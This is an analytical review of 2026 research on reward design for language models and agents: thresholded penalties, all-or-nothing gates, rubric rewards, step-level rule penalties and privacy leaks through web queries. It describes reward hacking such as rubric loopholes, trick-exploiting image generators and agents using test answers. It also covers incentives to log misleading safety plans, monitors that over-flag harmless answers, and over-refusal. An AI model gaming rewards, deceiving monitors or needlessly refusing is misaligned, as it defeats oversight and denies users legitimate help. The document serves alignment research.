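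In the two-option example from simulated control, a shortcut earned 1 and honest work earned 0.4, and no ordinary fixed penalty could reliably hold shortcuts to the budgeted tenth of attempts. With the thresholded penalty, any P above 0.6 makes a rate of exactly a tenth the best choice. The developer only has to make P large enough, which is much easier than finding an exact value.

In practice, the trainer has to estimate the average from a batch. If a policy takes the shortcut in a tenth of its attempts, 26% of batches of ten will contain at least two shortcuts by chance. In those batches, the penalty applies even though the policy is exactly on budget, and a large P makes the policy too cautious. Larger batches reduce this effect.

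Pandit and colleagues give a proof that the best policy under their objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if P is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. The theorem allows negative rewards, but the proof assumes that a compliant policy earns at least zero. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.1, so P = 10. A policy that earns 1 and exceeds the budget by 0.15 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It beats a compliant policy that earns −1, even though it exceeds the budget by more than ε. The proof works for negative rewards if P is at least 2R_max/ε.

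The bound can require a much larger P than necessary. In the two-option example, it would require P = 100 to keep the excess below 0.01, although any P above 0.6 prevents an excess altogether. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate P and don't calculate R_max, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the models they trained.

Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average rather than for each answer, because a limit on every answer would make training brittle. Their costs run from 0 to 1, and they call an answer safe if its cost is below 0.5. If d, the limit on average cost, were 0.5, a batch of 49 answers with a cost of 1 and 51 with a cost of 0 would average 0.49 and incur no penalty. Limiting the average excess over d instead, with answers below d counted as zero, would stop harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones without requiring every answer to be below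 d.

They do judge answers one by one in an optional later step. The model writes ten answers, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for that answer's own excess cost. They report that over 90% of answers were safe with this step, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

### Can a multiplier give the same guarantee?

Pandit and colleagues claim that it can't. They argue that multiplier methods guarantee compliance only for the average of the policies visited during training, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. The two-option example did behave this way, since each policy took the shortcut either always or never.

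That example had no KL term, and chat-model training normally does. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out what changes. For a fixed m, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp((R − m × C)/β),

where β is the strength of the KL term. This policy varies smoothly with m, and its average cost never rises as m rises. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget and the budget is tight enough to matter, there is a value of m at which a single policy meets it exactly.

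Suppose the starting model in the two-option example takes the shortcut half the time, and β is 0.1. The share of shortcuts under the best policy is then

1 / (1 + exp((m − 0.6)/0.1)),

which equals a tenth when m is about 0.82. One fixed multiplier and one policy are enough, with no averaging. Pandit and colleagues include a KL term too, so their claim that a multiplier can't offer such a guarantee is too strong. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also claims convergence for the final policy of a multiplier method, as opposed to the average.

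The thresholded penalty still has a practical advantage, because P only has to exceed 0.82, whereas m has to equal it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues find m by a simple search over sampled answers, without changing the language model. Both guarantees describe the best possible policy, but neither ensures that training a neural network will find it. Both also depend on a cost model that recognises harm.

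### A new cost model at the same time

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, and their evidence for this change is stronger. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without comparisons between answers. The original and new cost models then classified answers to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the answers each model classified as safe.

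| Answers written by | Cost model | Called safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 |
| New method | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| New method | New | 898 | 842 |

When either model classified an answer as safe, it was right more than 90% of the time. But at least 714 of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, and the old cost model passed only 86 of them, a false positive rate of at least 88%. For example, it flagged an answer that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and advised against it. Training a model against such a monitor creates a strong incentive to avoid sensitive words, even in refusals. The old model did much better on Dai and colleagues' own data, so the failure may be specific to the new prompts. However, it also did badly on XSTest, an outside benchmark of harmless questions with alarming words.

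Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons between answers. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five safety labels, so they argue that the ranking term can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's score above zero. Their calculation counts each answer's label once, but Dai and colleagues' formula counts two labels for every pair, so the balance doesn't change as the number of answers grows. Under that formula, the harmless answer in Pandit and colleagues' example scores −0.45 instead of +0.1. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a plain safety classifier as the cost and found it much less effective at reducing harm. The new model's better data may matter more than the lack of comparisons.

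In 1,172 human comparisons with Safe RLHF, the new method won 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The gap was much larger on 120 prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, where the new cost model judged 106 of the new method's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. But that cost model had also supplied the training signal.

None of these results isolates the effect of fixing the penalty, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. The closest is a test with the new cost model, where a moving weight between 3 and 10 left many answers to the trick prompts unsafe, while a fixed weight of 30 brought every answer below the threshold. The fixed weight was always at least three times as large, so the test doesn't show that fixing it helped. At 30, many harmless answers also became much less helpful.

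## Language models: all-or-nothing gates against weighted sums

Gates have worked better on language models than on the driving task, where training with one led to more collisions. In several experiments from 2026, a gate beat a weighted sum of similar judgements. The researchers think this is because a weighted sum lets a model make up for a breach with points it earns elsewhere. Their results mostly support this explanation, although some suggest that a softer rule would work just as well.

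### A safety plan that unlocks the reward

The chat model in *AUDITPLAN* writes a short plan before each answer. In the plan, it labels the user's request as harmless, as a jailbreak (an attempt to get harmful content) or as an attempt to extract confidential text, such as the model's hidden instructions. It then states whether it will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists constraints on the answer. The user sees only the answer, and the developer keeps the plan as a log. During training, a program compares the plan with the known category of each request.

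A model rewarded only for its answers can look safe by refusing anything suspicious. The reward rule in *AUDITPLAN*, FaithGate, gives a safe answer full reward only if the plan is correct.

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

These are base rewards. The trainer adds five weighted terms to them, for safety, leaks, plan quality, helpfulness and format.

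The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model. The baseline trained on a weighted sum of the same five terms, without the gated part. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, data and detectors. Two other versions had no structured plan. One trained on answers alone, and the other wrote a free-form explanation before answering.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Leaks | Harmless requests refused |
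|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Answers alone | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% |
| Free-form explanation | 18.9% | 0.88% | 9.8% |
| Plan, weighted sum | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Plan, FaithGate | 11.6% | 0.36% | 2.0% |

In tests with 300 jailbreak prompts and 300 harmless requests, FaithGate let through about 35 jailbreaks and refused about 6 harmless requests, compared with about 72 and 33 for the weighted sum. Reducing both kinds of error is hard because a model can usually make fewer of one by making more of the other. For example, training on answers alone led to fewer successful jailbreaks than the weighted sum but more needless refusals.

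The FaithGate figures are averages of three runs, which differed far less from each other than from the weighted sum. But the significance tests treat the weighted sum's result as a fixed number, so they don't allow for an unlucky baseline run. The leak rates are too low to show much. One leak in 300 prompts would be 0.33%, so the 0.10% reported for one FaithGate run can't be a simple count over those prompts. Larger models with 4 and 7 billion parameters also did well with FaithGate, but they weren't compared with a weighted sum.

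### How much of the gain comes from the gate

The weighted sum was a weak baseline. Models trained with it barely improved on supervised training, and they resisted jailbreaks less well than models trained on answers alone. *AUDITPLAN* doesn't report the weights or compare alternatives, so better weights might have narrowed the gap with the gate.

A more informative test halved all three constants in the reward table, to +1, −0.25 and −1. GRPO's standardisation cancels the reward's overall scale, so halving the constants while leaving the added terms unchanged had the same effect as doubling the weights on those terms. Jailbreaks then succeeded 24.6% of the time, slightly more often than under the weighted sum, and needless refusals rose to 6.8%. With +1, −0.5 and −2, jailbreaks succeeded only 12.9% of the time. Each setting had a single run, so the poor result with all three constants halved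 may be partly bad luck, but it suggests that a gate can lose its effect when too much of the reward comes from terms outside the gate.

The base table also ranks some mistakes in the wrong order. If the model mislabels a harmful request as harmless, it gets −0.5 for refusing and 0 for complying, so complying scores higher unless the added terms make up the difference. A weight above about 0.5 on the safety term would do that, but a weight of 0.3 would leave refusal at −0.2 if nothing else differed. In a group of eight mislabelled attempts, half refusals and half compliant answers, GRPO would then give the refusals an advantage of −1 and the compliant answers +1.

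*AUDITPLAN* states that the constants should rank a safe answer with a wrong plan above a malformed output, and a malformed output above an unsafe answer. The base table doesn't produce this order, and without the weights, readers can't tell whether the added terms correct this. Jailbreaks became much rarer, so the flaw can't have dominated training.

A second flaw is that the base reward encourages a model that gives an unsafe answer to log a plan that makes the request look harmless. An unsafe answer scores −2 if the model labelled the request correctly and 0 if the label was wrong. The share of correct labels still rose from 56% to 72% during FaithGate training, compared with 58% under the weighted sum. This figure covers all requests, so it doesn't show how honest the plans were when the answer was unsafe.

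FaithGate also had a good starting point. Before supervised training, the model wrote no valid plans, so every attempt would have had a base reward of zero. Afterwards, 64% of its plans were valid, compared with 98% for a model half the size, and 56% had the right label. If half of the attempts at a request have a correct plan, a group of eight has a less than 1% chance of containing no correct plans. Even a group without one can provide a signal, because a wrong plan with a safe answer gets a different reward from a malformed plan. Recognising a threat also makes a safe answer easier to give, so the plan and the answer improved together. In the driving experiment, by contrast, the gated reward also favoured speed, which made breaches more likely.

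### Buying off a breach

The argument about compensation is easiest to see with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the result. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a sports broadcast script. One criterion required only that the output be "a script", and the model returned Python code. The method adds a rule against each such loophole it finds. Suppose the rubric has ten ordinary criteria plus the new rule. If the code meets nine of the ten and breaks the rule, its average is 9/11, or 0.82. A real broadcast script that meets seven of the ten and follows the rule averages 8/11, or 0.73, so the code scores higher. Li and colleagues multiply the average by 1 if the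 answer follows all the added rules and by 0 if it breaks any. The code then gets 0 and the broadcast script keeps its 0.73.

A weighted sum could do the same if the rule weighed more than the other ten criteria combined, because an answer that broke the rule could not make up the lost points elsewhere. The argument therefore shows only that the penalty must be large enough, like the lower limit on P in the research agent's case. With a gate, the developer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty must be for each rubric.

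Li and colleagues write the rules during training. For each request, a judge compares the highest-scoring attempt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1, a stronger model. If the attempt met a criterion only by exploiting its wording, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule. Otherwise, in the full method, the judge looks for a real difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into an ordinary criterion.

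One experiment switched off the search for quality differences and compared two ways of enforcing the added rules in a 7-billion-parameter model. With the gate, the model scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions. When the rules counted towards a weighted average instead, it scored 3.4 and 80.8. These differences favour the gate but are small, and the repeated runs covered only the complete method.

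A gate also makes a bad rule more harmful, as Li and colleagues point out. An unjustified rule takes away all of an innocent answer's reward under a gate, but only a fraction of it under a weighted average. Two other judge models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when it had a reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it had none. Training without reference answers lowered the InfoBench score to 77.4, below both the weighted average and ordinary rubric training with no added rules (81.2). It still did better than either on Arena-Hard, with 4.4.

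### Higher scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests compensation in more detail. It trains models on medical questions with rubrics, then scores them in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, similar to those in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

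Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how each edit changed three rewards. The first was the weighted sum. The second grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The third, ProRubric, rewrote each group as a single description and added a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

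| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Merely rewording an answer changed each reward by about one point, so the smallest figures mean little. Under the weighted sum, a model could remove the key recommendation, name one extra item and still gain about six points. Grouping removed the reward for naming things, but the unnecessary test lowered the reward only under the failure clauses, because no criterion in the original list forbade it.

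Grouping also changes which improvements pay. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria that the model meets independently of each other, and training raises its chance of meeting one of them by ten percentage points. Under a weighted sum, this always adds 2.5% of the group's total weight to the expected reward. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the gain depends on the other three:

| Chance of meeting each of the other three | Gain, weighted sum | Gain, all-or-nothing |
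|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

A model that is close to meeting the whole group has a strong incentive to fix the last fault, but one that fails most of the group gains almost nothing from improving one part. A gate causes the same shortage of signal on hard tasks. ProRubric limits the problem by using two to five groups per question and adding up the rewards across groups, although a model can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

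### Does the rule have to be all-or-nothing?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then trained models on several versions of the reward, with three runs each.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
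| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone was not the problem. Changing the weights didn't help either (25.3), although this tested only one alternative set. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ProRubric scored 45.8 and the weighted sum scored 29.5.

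But an all-or-nothing rule wasn't necessary. Partial credit with four levels per group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. So did asking the judge to read the whole list and give one overall score, which involves no gate. The researchers therefore don't claim that a hard rule is better. None of the successful versions rewards each criterion separately. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

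In the version with a single group, the gate was so strict that about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards and so produced no reward signal. This version still matched ProRubric on appropriateness, and its coverage was only 1.5 points lower. Losing most of the signal evidently did less damage here than rewarding the wrong things, perhaps because the remaining third of the groups was enough to learn from over 300 training steps.

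Partial credit again lets the model trade compliance for task success. Suppose a developer multiplies the task reward by a compliance score between 0 and 1. An answer with a task reward of 1 and a compliance score of 0.8 gets 0.8, and beats a fully compliant answer with a task reward of 0.7. Only a compliance score of zero always reduces the reward to zero. But partial credit can help the model learn. If four attempts have compliance scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a hard gate requires 0.9, all four get nothing and the model learns nothing from them. Multiplication still distinguishes between them. This kind of soft gate therefore suits guidelines that come in degrees and that the model rarely meets in full at first. It makes less sense for a rule such as not using the test answers, where a minor breach can ruin the result.

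None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, since adding material that satisfies another group still raises the reward. Supervised training on example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, although it lowered scores on medical exam and science questions. For this task, using good examples instead of reinforcement learning mattered more than whether the reward was a gate or a weighted sum.

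The scores also come from a judge model rather than doctors. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on a weighted sum, but they disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. The pattern was also weaker in science, where grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5. The wording therefore mattered as well as the way the verdicts were combined.

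### Gating only the essential criteria

A rubric can also combine the two approaches by gating only some criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, and labels each criterion essential or additional. An answer gets zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or falls short of full marks on two of them. It also gets zero if it contains repetitive text or switches between languages. Otherwise, it gets the weighted sum of all its scores.

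Some scores bunch together, so Yu and colleagues stretch them before applying the gate, which makes the result depend on the other attempts in the group. For example, if three attempts score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, stretching turns these scores into 0, 0.33 and 1. With a pass mark of 0.5, the middle attempt fails even though its original score was above the mark. If the lowest score had been 0.2, the middle score would have become 0.5, which counts as a partial success. Stretching enlarges small differences between attempts, but the gate no longer enforces a fixed standard.

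Across three training datasets, the method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only correct final answers. That gain reflects the whole method, including the extra criteria and a specially trained judge, so it doesn't measure the gate's separate effect.

The judge's mistakes matter more once it controls a gate. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on answers designed to earn undeserved credit, for example by using impressive jargon in place of the requested fact. The judge gave such credit on 18.0% of the relevant criteria, and on 22.4% when it had access to the correct answers and the image, which it could copy from instead of reading the response. In their main safeguard, the judge only extracts a value from the response, and an ordinary program compares that value with the correct answer.

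### A veto that only removes gains

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to image generators. The main reward comes from a model trained on about 5 million votes to predict which images people prefer. Image generators learn to exploit this model, for instance by making pictures more photorealistic even when the user asked for a cartoon. Detectors look for such tricks, each only on requests where the trick would be a fault.

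Ban and colleagues use the detectors' verdicts only to take reward away. If the verdicts were added to the reward, the generator might learn to make images that score well with the detectors. They first standardise the preference score, so that an average image gets 0. If a detector finds a trick, a positive score becomes 0 and a negative score stays as it is. An image without tricks gets no bonus.

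This leaves some incentive to cheat, even with perfect detectors. Suppose an image would score −0.8 without a trick and +1.2 with one. The veto reduces the +1.2 to 0, so the generator still gains 0.8 from a trick that the detector caught. On a standardised scale, zero is average rather than low. The veto removes the whole gain only if the image would have scored at least 0 without the trick. The scores for following the request also stay in the reward, so a flagged image can still do well overall.

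In blind comparisons by users, the full method raised one generator's rating by 69 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. The method also included new rewards for following the request and averaged the weights of several trained models, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the veto alone.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole group

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the gate to whole groups of attempts instead of single attempts. Its tasks, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper, have a reference answer but no program that can check the result. The reward measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after reasoning, with extra weight on the words whose probability varies most between attempts.

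This reward can rank attempts that are all bad. In the revision task, some groups contained no meaningful revision at all, but GRPO still gave the attempts different advantages, and training eventually collapsed. Xu and colleagues therefore accept a group only if it passes two tests based on a short list of yes-or-no criteria:

1. At least a minimum number of attempts in the group must meet each criterion.
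2. The attempts with the highest rewards must each meet a minimum share of the criteria.

If the group fails either test, the trainer drops it from the update but keeps the task for later. To avoid impossible criteria, a model first checks that the reference answer meets them all.

Xu and colleagues argue against turning the same judgements into points, because errors in many small scores accumulate and the result depends on weights that are hard to choose. They report that their method beat strong baselines on four datasets and reached comparable performance up to two or three times faster. The new reward may account for much of these gains.

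Their gate works more like screening than like the gates above, because it passes or fails whole groups of attempts. When every attempt in a group fails a criterion, a gate on single attempts has the same effect. In mixed groups, an attempt that fails a criterion keeps its full reward if its group passes, and the model learns nothing from an attempt that meets every criterion if its group fails.

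## Agents penalised for steps taken on the way to a result

An agent on a long task may take dozens of actions before the result can be scored. Suppose it makes 30 tool calls and one of them deletes a file it never read. Penalising the whole attempt discourages all 30 calls, including the 29 good ones, while penalising that step discourages only the deletion.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train agents with penalties for steps that break a rule. Their example is an agent that makes phone calls for people, which could resolve a billing dispute but skip the bank's identity checks. A program compares each action with the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the words that make up the action get a score of −λ. If it does something a rule requires, they get +β. The attempt also earns its usual reward for the outcome. The trainer normalises the two kinds of score separately before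 adding them, much as Girgis and colleagues did for driving.

The experiments use simulated office work instead of phone calls. Under the rules, the agent must check a precondition before acting, must not repeat a request that someone has just refused, and must read a file before changing it. Models trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. When training also used the rule scores, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters broke a rule in almost no attempts, and their success rates stayed high.

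Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real commands on a computer. Over five training runs, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt with the penalty and 3.71 without it. The model issued about 13 productive commands per attempt with the penalty and 4 without it, so the drop in violations didn't come from doing less. But it solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it. Li and Shi acknowledge that these low success rates leave open how the penalty would affect an agent that can do the tasks.

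### Groups that all fail or all succeed

In the worked example, a penalty could still teach the agent something when every attempt in a group failed, while a gate could not. Li and Shi explain this by how much the rewards vary. If O is the outcome reward, Φ is the total rule score and the combined reward is O + βΦ, the variance within a group is

Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

When every attempt has the same outcome, only the middle term is left. This also happens late in training, when all attempts succeed. A gate helps then too, because it removes the reward from successes that broke a rule.

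Li and Shi studied groups of attempts that all fail, using software bugs far too hard for their 8-billion-parameter agent. The rule scores rewarded running tests and making edits, and penalised repeating a failed command or editing without testing. With outcome rewards alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With rule scores, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the penalised behaviour declined. Part of the increase is expected, because the rule scores directly rewarded those actions. Despite these better working habits, the agent still fixed essentially no bugs.

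### How a penalty ends in inaction

The range of penalties that work in the worked example implies that any penalty is too large if honest work earns nothing. Li and Shi tested this case with a 30-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies each step. The model lost points for every step the checker rejected and could not earn any. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid every penalty by attempting no steps.

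With a credit for progress alongside the penalty, one of three runs reached a perfect success rate and the other two collapsed. Three versions with credits and no penalty kept solving problems in every run.

The mixed version is more informative, because nobody would expect a penalty alone to teach a model to write proofs. In that version the model had something to gain from trying, and it still usually gave up. The choice of what to penalise probably matters. Rejected steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so penalising them meant penalising the attempt, whereas an agent can administer a computer without deleting its files.

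Two of Li and Shi's design rules come from results like these. The first is to keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act and use penalties only to shape how it does the task. The second is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. But a program can check for a rejected proof step, so the second rule as written would allow the penalty that failed. It would be safer to also ask whether a competent agent can finish the task without incurring the penalty.

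Inaction also appeared in simulated airline customer service. With generic rules, such as confirming before making a call, the agent stopped placing risky calls within a few rounds. Rules from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this but still didn't beat training on outcomes alone. Over 20 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with outcomes alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with rules about which changes the airline permits. Such rules can exclude forbidden changes but can't identify which permitted change the customer wants.

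### Credits for compliance, and when to remove them

Another design rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the required action, so that the agent has a goal to move towards. In ablations, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. In a chain of file operations, the agent needed twice as many attempts to reach the target success rate when the trainer added the same scores to the attempt's total instead of attaching them to individual steps.

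A credit for a required step works only if the agent sometimes takes that step. In one task, writing to a protected file had no effect unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule, and no method based on reward alone ever succeeded. One scripted demonstration was enough for the agent to succeed on every new instance. The full method therefore starts with a few demonstrations.

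*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) rewards compliance over the whole attempt, using the weighted share of procedural rules that the attempt satisfies. This score makes up half the reward, with a quarter for the right answer and a quarter for similarity to a correct sequence of calls. On procedures that a 4-billion-parameter model had not seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. In these tasks, the agent finds the answer by following the procedure, so compliance and success rise together. For the research agent, breaking the guideline makes success easier.

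That difference also affects the advice to remove the rule scores once compliance is stable. Li and Shi found that keeping them on the file tasks led to bloated, over-compliant attempts and lower final success. In theorem proving, where the model earned credit for real progress towards a proof, removing the credit had no clear effect. The model reached 90% success after 4.4 rounds with the credit kept and 5.3 with it phased out.

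Removing the penalty is safe if breaking the rules brings no advantage, but Li and Shi themselves argue that violations often raise apparent success. If outcome training continues without the penalty, a research agent that had stopped using the test answers would have a reason to start again. When breaking a guideline brings an advantage, the developer could phase out the credits and keep the penalty.

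### Can a learned judge score the steps?

The last design rule is to avoid learned judges of compliance. In a customer-service task where the agent at first failed every attempt, Li and Shi compared a rule-checking program with a judge that used the same model as the agent. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. After training with the program, the agent averaged 0.38 violations per attempt and succeeded 33% of the time. After training with the judge, it averaged 0.94 violations and never succeeded. A frozen copy of the judge did equally badly, so changes in the judge during training were not the cause, and Li and Shi instead blame its false flags.

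But the program's success rate had a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. The program may therefore have shown an advantage in only one run. A second test, on the airline tasks, supports the rule better. The model was fairly good at spotting its own failed attempts, but its success rate fell to zero when its judgements became the training reward.

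Learned judges have worked for search agents. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that training an agent only for correct answers could triple its rate of harmful output compared with the underlying model. They added training on harmful requests, in which a language model judges the final answer and each search query. The agent earns credit for each safe query and is penalised for each unsafe one. Later queries count for less, and only a limited number count, so the agent can't keep collecting credit by searching forever. Harmful outputs from a 7-billion-parameter agent fell by over 90%, and it answered ordinary questions about as well as an agent trained only for correct answers.

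*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) replaces the judge's verdict with a measurement taken inside a frozen copy of the original model. When a query begins, the method checks how far the copy's internal state points in a direction associated with harmful searches and subtracts a penalty based on the result. The researchers tried three penalty sizes to avoid overwhelming the task reward. The penalty restored the original model's level of safety with little loss in question answering. Unlike Li and Shi's customer-service agent, these search agents could already earn rewards for correct answers, so they had an incentive to keep acting when the judge made mistakes.

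### Private facts in a series of web queries

A research agent can break a privacy guideline with web searches that each look harmless. In *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), agents answer chains of questions using a company's private documents and the open web, and each answer supplies a detail needed for a later question. One private document gives a retailer's online traffic growth as 15%, and the next question requires finding a public document with the same figure. An agent might search the web for the retailer's traffic growth and then for something else that was 15%. Anyone who sees both queries, such as the search provider, can guess the private figure.

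To measure this, Gurung and colleagues give the agent's web queries to a second language model, which tries to answer questions about the private documents and to state facts from them without being asked. A run counts as a leak if any answer or statement is at least partly right. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent on a company that did not appear in training. A chain counts as solved only if every answer in it is correct.

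| Training | Chains solved | Runs that leak | Web queries per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| None, with a privacy warning in the prompt | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Task success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Task success with a privacy penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for task success made leaks more common, partly because the agent sent more queries, which gave an observer more to work with. The privacy penalty removed most of the leaks and lowered task success by about one point. The agent reduced leaks by changing what it wrote in its queries, and it still searched the web more than the untrained model did. The share of its web queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

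### Blaming a query for what it adds

A run may involve more than 30 calls to the model, and Gurung and colleagues found that a single reward at the end gave unstable training. They instead score two kinds of step, planning searches and choosing documents to read. Each step competes only with steps of the same kind at the same question. A planning step earns:

- 1.25 if it finds the document that contains the answer
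- 1 if the agent already has that document and stops searching
- 0.25 if it searches the right source, private or public, without finding the document
- −1 if the program cannot read the output
- 0 otherwise.

Choosing the right document from the search results earns 1 and choosing others earns 0. Planning steps that send web queries also get a privacy penalty. A trained classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. Let w be the batch of queries the agent has just sent, and let W be that batch together with its earlier queries for the current and previous questions. Then

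direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

combined cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

privacy reward = −max(direct cost, combined cost).

Suppose the earlier queries have a leak probability of 0.4, the new batch alone has 0.3, and together they have 0.8. The direct penalty is 0 and the combined penalty is 0.8 − 0.5, so the new batch receives a penalty of 0.3. If the agent then sends a harmless query that leaves the total at 0.8, that query receives no penalty, even though the run leaks. A penalty on the whole run would have discouraged the harmless query too.

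The direct cost matters once something has leaked. Suppose the next batch states a private fact outright. It has a probability of 0.9 on its own and raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9, so its combined cost is only 0.1, but its direct cost is 0.4. Without the direct cost, leaks after the first would be penalised only lightly, which is the problem of marginal deterrence again.

Gurung and colleagues retrained the agent with each part of the penalty formula alone. Leaks occurred in 15.1% of runs with only the direct penalty, and in 14.5% with only the penalty for what a batch revealed in combination with others. With the full formula, leaks occurred in 6.5% of runs. Task success was about the same in all three cases. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be luck.

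The formula penalises whichever query completes the leak. If the first query names the company and the second contains the figure, the second gets the penalty, even though leaving out the name would also have prevented the leak. The formula can also miss clues spread over more than two queries, because W doesn't reach back that far.

Even with the penalty, a revealing query increases the agent's expected reward if it raises the chance of finding the right document by more than 50 percentage points. Finding that document earns 1 more than searching the right source and missing it, while the penalty for a leak is 0.5 even if the classifier is certain.

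The classifier caught 76.3% of the leaking sets of queries in a test, and 62.5% of its flags were correct. Given the share of leaks in that test, it must have flagged about 19% of the sets that did not leak. In the worked example, a false positive rate of 5% was enough to make every penalty fail on the hard task. False flags did less harm here, probably because a doubtful flag carries a small penalty and because the agent earns 0.25 for searching the right source. That credit works like the subsidy for taking part. The agent could collect it with a vague query, but a successful search earns five times as much.

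### The leaks that remain

A leak rate of 6.5% is about one run in fifteen. If runs leak independently, a company that uses the agent ten times has a 49% chance of at least one leak. Many of these leaks are partial. The second model stated a private fact completely and without a prompting question in only 0.6% of runs. But the measure counts all private facts as equally sensitive, so the rate doesn't show how much damage the remaining leaks would do. An observer who could combine queries from several tasks might learn more, which Gurung and colleagues didn't test.

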